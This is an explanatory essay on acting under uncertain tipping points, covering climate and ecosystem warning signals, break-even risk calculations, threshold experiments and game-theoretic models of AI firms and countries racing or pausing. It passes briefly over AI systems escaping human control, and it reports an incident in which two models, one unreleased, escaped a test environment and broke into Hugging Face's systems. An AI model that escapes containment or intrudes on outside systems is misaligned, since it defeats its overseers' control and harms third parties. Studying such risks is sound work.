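Some evidence also points against an early collapse. *Atlantic circulation could be more resilient to global warming than was thought* (2025), a comment in *Nature*, describes an analysis that found a total collapse unlikely this century. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in simulations are permanent shifts between two stable states or temporary responses. The evidence that the AMOC is losing stability is considerably better than the evidence for any particular collapse date.

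A correct warning may not show what is about to happen. Lohmann (2025), *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, models an AMOC that can shut down one region at a time. Different measurements of the AMOC then show different trends, which makes it hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when. A warning may also require more data than anyone has. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signals up to 250 years before the collapse in a climate model, but detecting them required about 550 years of monitoring.

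## Changing the decision when a warning comes or fails to come

Even a good warning signal is sometimes wrong, so a planner needs a way to act on one without treating it as proof. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Work out the break-even risk, the probability of crossing at which taking the next step and stopping are equally good.
2. Once the signal has come, or failed to come, revise the probability of a crossing by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating odds on new evidence.
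3. Advance if the revised probability is below the break-even risk, and stop if it is above.

If a safe step gains g, a crossing costs D and the chance of crossing is p, the step is worth (1 − p)g − pD on average. This is zero when

p = g / (g + D),

which is the break-even risk. For a very small step, the formula turns into the marginal rule. The gain should include the value of any further steps that this one makes possible.

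Suppose a safe step gains 1 and a crossing loses 19. The break-even risk is 1/20, or 5 percent. If the next step has a 10 percent chance of crossing, a planner without a signal should stop, because advancing would lose 1 on average.

Now suppose the planner has a signal that warns before 80 percent of crossings and gives a false alarm before 30 percent of safe steps. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such steps.

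| | Crossings | Safe steps | Total | Risk of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| Silence | 20 | 630 | 650 | 3% |
| All steps | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A warning raises the risk to 23 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to 3 percent. Since 3 percent is below the break-even risk, the planner should advance when no warning comes. Out of 1,000 steps, this brings 630 gains of 1 and 20 losses of 19, for a net gain of 250, or 0.25 per step.

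The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a crossing start at 1 to 9. A warning multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Each multiplier depends on both error rates. In the 20-minute data of Proverbio and colleagues, for example, the temperature alarm went off in all ten beehives, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and gives the beekeeper no information.

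The starting risk matters just as much, because this signal can change the decision only if the risk starts between about 2 and 16 percent. If it starts at 1 percent, a warning raises it only to 2.6 percent, and the planner should still advance. If it starts at 20 percent, the absence of a warning lowers it only to 6.7 percent, and the planner should still stop.

For climate tipping points, Du Plessis and colleagues list model simulations, records of past climates and expert judgement as sources for the starting probability. That probability has to allow for the chance that there is no tipping point. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, point out that a system can lose resilience for reasons other than an approaching tipping point, and they propose a way to estimate the probability that one exists.

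### When a signal is worth having

A signal has value only if it can change what the planner does. In the example, the signal is worthless if the break-even risk is below 3 percent, because the planner should then stop whatever the signal shows, or above 23 percent, because the planner should then always advance. The next table varies the loss but keeps the same signal and 10 percent risk.

| Loss D | Break-even risk | Average result without the signal | With the signal | Value of the signal |
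|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.70 (advance) | 0.70 (always advance) | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.50 (advance) | 0.55 (advance on silence) | 0.05 |
| 9 | 10% | 0 (either) | 0.45 (advance on silence) | 0.45 |
| 19 | 5% | 0 (stop) | 0.25 (advance on silence) | 0.25 |
| 49 | 2% | 0 (stop) | 0 (always stop) | 0 |

The signal is most valuable when the planner would otherwise be undecided. Du Plessis and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, where a protective action has no downside. People should take that action whether or not a warning comes, so even a perfect warning would not improve the decision.

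A useful signal can make a planner stop sooner or go further. With a loss of 4, the planner would have advanced without the signal, and having it cuts the chance of crossing the threshold from 10 to 2 percent. With a loss of 19, the planner would have stopped without the signal, and having it raises that chance from zero to 2 percent. The signal makes the planner better off on average in both cases, even though it increases the risk of catastrophe in the second.

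Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2025), in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, model a manager who repeatedly decides how hard to use an ecosystem. An indicator rises as the tipping point gets nearer, and the manager receives a warning if the indicator passes a trigger value. The indicator works only while the system is under stress, so the manager has to take some risk to get a reading. According to a summary by the University of Augsburg, the manager starts more cautiously than one without a warning system, but takes more risk later if no warning comes. The total risk of tipping may end up higher than without the warning system.

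The 0-to-100 case shows why the start is more cautious. With a loss of 40 and no signal, the planner goes to 60, and the number of steps makes no difference. Suppose instead that the planner has two moves and a perfect signal sounds whenever the threshold lies less than 25 units ahead. One of the best plans is to go to 35, stay there if the signal sounds, and otherwise go on to 60. This lowers the chance of a crossing from 60 to 35 percent and raises the average result from 18 to about 25. Splitting the advance helps here because the planner learns at 35 whether going on to 60 is safe.

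### Where to set the alarm

Du Plessis and colleagues describe one way to choose the trigger, which is to take the point on the detection curve closest to the corner with no errors. This treats missing 10 percent of crossings as no worse than giving false alarms before 10 percent of safe steps, which is rarely right. They note that a forecaster can instead weight the errors by the harm each one causes.

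In the example with a loss of 19, suppose a lower trigger would catch 95 percent of crossings but give false alarms before half of the safe steps. This point is further from the corner than the original one, but advancing when no warning comes now yields 0.45 − 0.005 × 19, or about 0.36, compared with 0.25 before. The yield is higher because the planner avoids three quarters of the crossings that the original trigger missed.

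The safest trigger is not the most valuable one either, because an alarm that always sounds prevents every gain along with every crossing. Diekert and colleagues conclude that the trigger should lie somewhere between the value that adds most to the manager's returns and the one that reduces risk the most. A companion paper, *Early warning systems* (Heyen, Diekert and colleagues, 2025), shows that the best design also depends on the size of the damage and the decision-maker's attitude to risk. An alarm that suits a regulator may therefore be wrong for the company it regulates, even if both accept the same science.

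### Silence from tests that share a blind spot

If one silent test lowers the risk from 10 to 3 percent, more silent tests can lower it much further, provided they are independent. Each silence then multiplies the odds of a crossing by 0.29 again. But tests often fail for the same reason. Suppose none of the tests can detect a certain type of crossing, so they behave exactly as they do before a safe step. The table compares three sets of tests in which a single test, used once, catches 80 percent of crossings.

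| Silent tests in a row | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk if all miss the same 10% of crossings | Risk if all miss the same 29% of crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

In the last column, each test always detects crossings outside the blind spot, so the first silent test rules them all out and further tests add nothing. In general, if the blind spot covers a share b of crossings and the starting risk is p, no number of silent tests can bring the risk below pb/(pb + 1 − p).

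A planner who wrongly assumes the tests are independent can advance when the risk is too high. With a loss of 199, the break-even risk is 0.5 percent. Three silent tests seem to justify advancing, but if the tests share even the smaller blind spot, the true risk is more than twice the break-even level and remains so no matter how many tests the planner adds.

Rising variance and rising correlation are likely to fail in the same cases, since both depend on critical slowing down and usually come from the same record. Neither warns of a collapse caused by a single large shock. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that error bars do not cover this problem, because analysts calculate them assuming the model is right, and there is no accepted way to find the probability that it is. Adding one test based on a different principle helps a planner more than adding several of the same kind.

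Warnings can also share a cause. For example, filling gaps in a record or smoothing it can change both its variance and its correlation. Two independent warnings would raise the risk from 10 to 44 percent, but if a change in data processing set off both, the second adds nothing and the risk is 23 percent, the same as after one warning.

### Whether the warning comes in time

So far the planner has received the signal before taking the step. Suppose instead that the signal arrives after the step has begun, and that half of the correct warnings come too late for the planner to stop. The signal then prevents only 40 percent of crossings, and the average result of starting falls from 0.25 to −0.51. With a loss of 19, the planner should start only if at least 84 percent of the correct warnings arrive in time.

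In *Turning back from the brink* (2009), Biggs, Carpenter and Brock studied this problem in a model of a lake fishery. Large fish eat smaller fish, which eat the young of the large ones. If the large fish become too scarce, the small fish multiply and keep them scarce. This can happen when anglers catch too many large fish, or when people who build houses along the shore clear away the fallen trees in which young fish hide.

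How late the manager can act depends on which activity is causing the shift. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that when angling is the cause, cutting the catch can still prevent a permanent change 10 years after the shift has begun. When shoreline building is the cause, restoration has to start at least 45 years before the shift, because new trees take decades to grow and fall into the water.

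The indicators rise strongly only once the shift is under way. Even a warning that is never wrong would therefore come decades too late to save the lake if the threat is construction, though it would come early enough if the threat is fishing.

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, asked how much notice a manager needs to stop a lake from turning murky with algae. In their model, phosphorus enters the lake either directly from factories or through the soil from farms. They modeled a slow response, in which the manager does nothing for 10 years and then takes 50 more to halve the pollution, and a fast one, in which the manager acts at once and ends the pollution within two years.

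| Source of phosphorus | Response | Notice needed to prevent the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Slow | 30 years |
| Farms | Fast | 35 years |
| Farms | Slow | 70 years |

Even the fast response needs 35 years when farms are the source, because the soil keeps releasing phosphorus long after farmers stop adding it. The shift comes from phosphorus that the lake bed returns to the water. In the farm case, this process reaches 0.1 percent of its full strength about 60 years before the shift, and 1 percent about 22 years before. A manager who detected it at 0.1 percent would be too late for the slow response, and at 1 percent too late even for the fast one. Acting late still shortens the lake's recovery.

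*Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly* (Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues, 2025) found that when the pressure on a system rises quickly, the usual warning signals appear only after the system has passed the tipping point. A planner who raises the pressure faster therefore loses advance warning as well as time to react.

### Going past the threshold and coming back

A warning that arrives after the crossing is not always useless. Near a fold, the forces on a system almost cancel out, so it moves away from its old state slowly at first. If the pressure drops back soon enough, the system can still return. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a condition for such a safe overshoot:

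d × R × t² ≤ 16,

where R is the furthest distance past the threshold and t is the time spent past it. The quantity d measures how sensitive the system is. It equals the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance still to go, measured shortly before the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is at 60, and at level 50 the system's recovery rate is 0.5 a year. Then d is 0.5²/10 = 0.025. A planner whose overshoot peaks at 1 unit has about 25 years to get back below 60, and one whose overshoot peaks at 4 units has about 13. In a system that recovers twice as fast, d is four times as large and each planner has half as long. Slow systems such as ice sheets and ocean currents therefore allow more time to reverse an overshoot, although their slowness also makes the crossing harder to detect.

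Ritchie and colleagues tested the condition on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight into space. The reflected share is about 0.47 today, and the model's threshold is about 0.53. The modeled monsoon recovered after an overshoot of 0.02 that lasted 11 of the model's time units, but not after an overshoot of 0.03 that lasted 13.3 units.

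The condition holds only if the overshoot is small and the pressure changes slowly compared with the system. For larger overshoots, the safe time shrinks faster than the formula implies, according to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024). Random shocks make time spent just below the threshold risky too. If one system affects another, as a melting ice sheet may affect an ocean current, the safe limit also depends on how strongly they are linked and how fast each one changes. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for this case.

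These results help less when nobody knows where the threshold is, because d and R both depend on its location. A planner can still learn from the formula that quick retreat is valuable and that doubling the time past the threshold cuts the safe overshoot to a quarter.

Delay can make recovery much slower even when a shift is reversible. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2020) describes simulations of a lake polluted by household sewage. A town that acts at once restores the lake easily, but if the town's policy takes effect five years after the tipping point, restoration takes close to 40 years.

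### What people do with warnings

Diekert and colleagues note that managers do not yet use statistical warning signals of tipping points directly, so there is little evidence on whether these signals improve real decisions. Experiments can at least show how people respond when they see a risk growing.

In Tan and Basten's *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, 180 students in China each looked after an imaginary machine for 20 rounds. The machine earned 1 at every stage, but its chance of breaking down, which was always shown on screen, kept rising. A player could end the round by paying 1 for maintenance or wait and risk a larger loss. The best rule is to pay once the chance of a breakdown exceeds the break-even risk, which depends on how much more a breakdown costs than maintenance.

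| Loss from a breakdown | Break-even risk | Risk at which players acted | Breakdowns under the best rule | Actual breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 18% of rounds | 40% of rounds |
| 6 | 17% | 16% | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% | 72% | 54% |

Players acted at nearly the same risk whatever the size of the loss. They were too cautious when the loss was small and too slow when it was large, which is the more worrying error for catastrophes. They also tolerated more risk when it could rise by more per stage, although this should not have mattered. With a loss of 4, they waited until the risk reached 27 percent when it could rise by up to 15 percentage points per stage, compared with 17 percent when it could rise by up to 5.

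Tan and Basten think anticipated regret explains most of this. Players dislike paying for maintenance that may prove unnecessary, but also dislike a breakdown they could have prevented. The number of earlier decisions also matters. In a version where the risk stayed at 10 percent, players still became more likely to pay after several stages. Researchers and practitioners who work on machine maintenance behaved much like the students. The stakes were small and every player could try again, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a government would treat a single irreversible risk. But the players knew the exact risk, which made their task easier than interpreting an uncertain signal.

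Managers may fail to use a quick remedy even when they have one. Fishing is the kind of pressure that Biggs and colleagues found managers could reduce in time, but *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* reports that overfishing pushed western Baltic cod past a tipping point in the early 2000s. The paper attributes the stock's collapse to management failures and adds that climate change now helps to keep it low.

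False alarms make it harder to act on the next warning. Du Plessis and colleagues list lost credibility and the expense of unnecessary action among the harms of false alarms. In the worked example, 270 of every 350 warnings are false, so a manager who dismisses a warning is right 77 percent of the time. But advancing after a warning loses about 3.6 on average, and ignoring one warning in five cancels the signal's entire benefit of 0.25 per step.

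A planner who stops at every warning may never learn which warnings were correct, because nobody finds out which steps would have crossed the threshold. People who judge the warnings by what happened will see only the gains they gave up by stopping.

### Fixing the response in advance

One remedy is to decide in advance what to do if the warning comes and what to do if it doesn't. The planner can calculate the best response to each case beforehand, as in the worked example, so committing to those responses loses nothing if the estimates are right. It also saves time. In Contamin and Ellison's slow response, the manager does nothing for the first 10 years.

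A commitment also protects the planner from arguments that can be made after any warning. Someone who wants to continue can truthfully say that most warnings are false, but the break-even calculation already accounts for that. The objection justifies advancing only if it comes with new evidence about this particular warning.

Biggs and colleagues recommend research into critical indicator levels, at which managers should act, instead of methods that only detect a change. Dutch flood planners already work in a similar way. According to *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, an adaptive plan sets out which indicators to monitor, and how and when they should trigger new policy or research. The Delta Programme, the national flood protection plan, tracks indicators including projected sea-level rise, how often the storm barriers close, and how much sand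 the coast needs. Several of these measure the strain on the defences directly, so planners can respond to them without knowing whether an ice sheet has tipped.

A usable commitment has to name the trigger, the action, the person who must take it and the deadline. It should also state what would allow the activity to resume. Du Plessis and colleagues cite work showing that an intervention can itself make the usual indicators uninformative or misleading, so the end of a warning may not be enough to justify resuming.

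The response also needs to change as the activity advances. In the worked example, when the starting risk is 10 percent, the planner advances if no warning comes. If the next step starts with a risk of 20 percent, the risk remains above the break-even level even when no warning comes, and a rule of "continue unless the alarm sounds" would take the planner too far. The commitment should therefore include a level beyond which the planner takes no further step, even without a warning.

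## Deciding when rivals are advancing too

So far we have assumed that a single planner controls the level. Often several parties raise it, and each keeps the gains from its own steps while all share the loss from crossing the threshold. Even if each party applies the marginal rule correctly to its own gains and losses, together they can go much too far.

In the 0-to-100 case, suppose that crossing the threshold causes a total loss of 80. A single planner who bears all of it stops at 20. If two parties split the loss equally, each bears only 40, so one or the other will want to advance another unit until the level reaches 60.

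| Parties | Loss to each | Level at which they stop | Average total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | −6 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | −16 |

A party that stops alone does even worse. Suppose two parties have safely reached level 20, and each can either stop there or go on until the level reaches 60. If both go on, each takes 20 units. The table gives one party's average result from level 20 onward.

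| | Rival stops | Rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −20 |
| Go on | 10 | −5 |

Each party does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It disappears if each would lose 100 or more from a crossing, because neither would then gain by taking even the first unit.

### Experiments with a shared threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave in such a situation. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the other ten at €1. Buying a chip represented restraint, such as cutting emissions. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students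 proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. The other two failed because one member in each bought far fewer chips than promised. Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain. All ten groups that faced a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20 avoided it.

Uncertainty about the threshold was much more damaging. When it could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The tenth had a 7 percent chance and also lost. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three of the ten groups had some chance, at most 20 percent, and all three lost.

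The difference comes from how a chip's price compares with its benefit to the buyer. If the threshold is known and the others have bought their share, a member's last chip costs €1 and saves that member €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within the range reduces the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, so buying a €1 chip loses €0.80, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

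By this reasoning, buying is worthwhile if the range is no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with three narrower ranges, using ten groups for each, and compared the results with those from 2012.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought by a group | Members who kept their pledge |
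|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 (if it completes the total) | 8 | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 | 77 | 18% |

With the 145–155 range, the other six groups each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With the 140–160 range, no group had any chance, although one fell one chip short of 140. Narrowing the range from 100 chips wide to 20 raised average contributions by half but saved no group. Better science may therefore do little to prevent the loss until it narrows the range enough.

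Earlier experiments did not show such a sharp dividing line. In the studies that Barrett and Dannenberg review, groups did worse when the range became very wide, but moderate widening made no significant difference. Those groups typically had five members who could not communicate, and every player played all the ranges in turn. Related experiments suggest that cooperation suffers most when players do not even know the odds of each threshold location, and that groups do better if members signal early that they will contribute their fair share. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none, since players contribute more when facing one than when facing only gradual damage.

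### When an unknown threshold supports caution

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) shows that an unknown threshold can also help rivals hold back. In the model, several users share a resource that renews fully after each period unless their total use exceeds a fixed threshold. If it does, the resource collapses permanently, no matter how far they overshot. The users know one level of total use that has proved safe.

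Each step reveals only whether it was safe, so the users, like a single planner, have no reason to explore more than once. How far they go depends on how valuable the level already known to be safe is. If it is valuable enough, no user goes beyond it, which is also the best outcome for the group. If it is less valuable, they take one step, larger than a single planner would take, and stay at the new level if they survive. If it is worth very little, they use up the resource at once.

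Diekert's 2015 draft of *Threatening Thresholds?* includes an example with a flat prior, in which a user's benefit is the square root of the amount used. The table applies the example's formulas to the 0-to-100 scale and shows the total use that each number of users would choose if benefits in the next period count 80 percent as much as benefits now.

| Level known to be safe | One planner | Five users | Ten users |
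|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 71 | 100 |
| 30 | 39 | 63 | 92 |
| 50 | 50 | 54 | 75 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Ten users stay at the safe level only if it is at least 64, while a single planner stays there if it is at least 38. These figures assume heavy discounting, which Diekert chose to make the effect of rivalry easy to see. If the next period counts 95 percent as much as the current one, the minimums fall to 43 for ten users and 34 for one planner.

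Game theorists call these equilibria, combinations of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. There is always a second equilibrium, in which everyone takes as much as possible because everyone else does. But in Diekert's example with ten users, over a wide range of safe levels, a user should hold back even if the others are more likely than not to take as much as they can.

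Caution is possible here because a user who goes too far risks permanently losing a share of the resource. A user who takes an extra step also keeps the whole gain for only one period, after which all users share the larger total equally. This assumption may fit boat operators who take tourists to see the same whales, one of Diekert's examples. It fits AI companies less well, because a company that moves ahead may keep its lead.

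### Reconciling the model with the experiments

The two results are compatible because in both settings each party compares its own gain from a step with the added risk times its own loss. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had too little to lose for a range of 100 chips. By the paper's formula, an expensive chip would have paid for itself only if each student stood to lose at least €95. Diekert's users hold back if their share of the safe level is worth much more to them than one period of extra use. In both cases, the decision depends mainly on the hazard rate at that point, which is lower when the range is wide.

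The starting points also differ. The students faced certain disaster unless they paid to prevent it, whereas Diekert's users are safe as long as they do nothing new. Countries that have to cut emissions to avoid a threshold are more like the students. AI companies are more like Diekert's users if their current models are safe, but not if they have already crossed the threshold.

Even if caution is an equilibrium, people may not reach it. Diekert cites an experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which players failed to settle on the cautious equilibrium when a dangerous one also existed, though it is unclear whether they could communicate. In Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement when the threshold is known. When the threat is too diffuse to do that, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty that people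 can control. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, so joining was worthwhile for each country as long as the others joined.

### Two firms and a moving safe level

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and better preparation by institutions raise the safe level of capability at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

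There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safe level. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The chance of a disaster per unit of time either rises with the distance above the safe level or is the same at any distance above it. If the firms pause, the risk continues until the safe level rises to the leader's capability. Only the leader's capability affects the risk, so a firm that is behind adds none by catching up.

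A firm's profit per unit of time is

e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit if they advance together. Racing means moving at full speed for ever. Pacing, for two firms level with each other at the safe level, means advancing only as fast as safety does.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they accept the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual risk, which may be rising. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more to both firms than pacing.

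If its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival does not slow down in return. Racing everywhere therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds this higher figure. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the higher one is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
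|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Pacing forever is worth 0.40 times a firm's initial rate of profit, and racing only 0.345 times. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can get the other to pace just by slowing down. In their example, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival draws level, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.340 times its initial rate of profit, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

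The firms therefore face a problem of trust, which they can help solve by threatening to race forever if either firm stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both firms.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace give up less growth. A higher hazard and greater patience also help. But even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader in the model keeps racing if safety is far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and would itself be dangerous.

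The firms also count only their own lost profits. In the example, a hazard of 0.4 would not restrain them, although it might be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted harm to others too.

### If the firms do not know the safe level

In this model, both firms know the safe level at every moment, so they can follow it without risk. Uncertainty could remove much of the benefit of pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the safe level, and there is an even chance that the true safe level is slightly below the measured one. Firms that pace at the measured level then have an even chance of facing the full hazard. On average, pacing is worth 0.347 times the initial rate of profit, barely more than the 0.345 from racing. The firms could leave a margin for error, but they would give up some growth.

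Uncertainty could also make a breach hard to recognise. If one firm honestly believes the safe level is higher, its rival may think it is cheating and start the race that the threat was meant to prevent. An agreed limit that both firms can measure would avoid this, even if neither knows exactly where the danger begins.

A pause would end the risk immediately if the threshold is fixed and a crossing would be noticed at once, as in Diekert's model. It does not do so when firms are already above the safe level in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

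### How secrecy weakens restraint

AI companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during a lag of L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but the lead remains.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained however long the lag. Between the two, pacing is sustainable only up to a maximum lag. The next table applies their formula to the earlier numbers, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the safe level.

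| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

A firm that races while its rival stands still doubles its profit in about 0.35 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, a firm would have to reveal its progress within about a quarter of that time.

Firms can therefore gain by making their progress visible, provided their rivals do so too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, access to a company's internal work. This would shorten the lag without requiring the company to release its models.

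The model probably understates the problem, because it assumes that AI systems create no risk before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a developer that keeps its lead secret also hides some of the risk.

### Could a moratorium be in a country's own interest?

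*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that could build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically relevant mental work. Each country decides once whether to race or to pause. A country is more likely to win if it races, but if it wins that way, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. A country that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, with no risk of losing control.

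A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs both countries C. If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

Here, s is the 85 percent chance that a racing winner stays in control, and q is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where a larger σ means that a lead in capability has less effect on who wins. A similar formula gives the cost above which a country should pause even if its rival races. The table shows both results for two equally capable countries.

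| W | σ | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, each country should pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. In the first row, a government that considers losing control ten times as bad as a safe win is good should pause even if its rival does not, so it needs no treaty or trust to justify pausing.

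Countries with unequal chances of winning may choose differently. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.2, and one country has an 80 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If C is between about 0.3 and 1.8, the leader should pause but the other country should race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only two countries and a single decision, with no option between racing and pausing. They also treat each country as one rational actor and assume that both agree on C and that the contest ends when one of them succeeds. They expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

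The model also assumes that the pause is perfectly safe and that someone always wins in the end, so it describes careful development better than an indefinite ban. Its formulas assume that someone can build superintelligence, although Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

They cite opinion polls, expert warnings and the creation of national AI safety institutes as evidence that governments may come to see the cost as high enough. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts C above the required level. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

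### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list that a GitHub user made that day (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 people. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and almost a quarter signed anonymously. The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026).

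Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

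The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the companies to have that option later, with support from a third party.

They explained that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be the problem of trust in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by racing even if it is sure that its rivals will slow down, so an agreement needs penalties. If the problem is trust, reliable evidence that the others are slowing down may be enough. The tools the signers requested could help in both cases, because nobody can penalise a breach without detecting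 it.

The signatures probably change the companies' incentives very little. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, nearly all players kept their pledges when doing so served their own interests, and most broke them when it did not. But the statement showed each company that many people at its rivals shared the concern, which is useful if the main obstacle is distrust.

Support has since grown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei publicly called for slower development in September, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies.

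Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could be very expensive. American companies and officials also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A pact among American companies would reduce the pressure they put on one another, but they would still face pressure from rivals abroad.

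## Applying the rules to the growth of frontier AI capability

Frontier AI companies train each new generation of models with more computing power and better algorithms. The models become more useful, but one of them might cross a catastrophic threshold, for example by escaping human control. Before choosing a rule for the next step, a decision-maker has to define the level that the threshold applies to.

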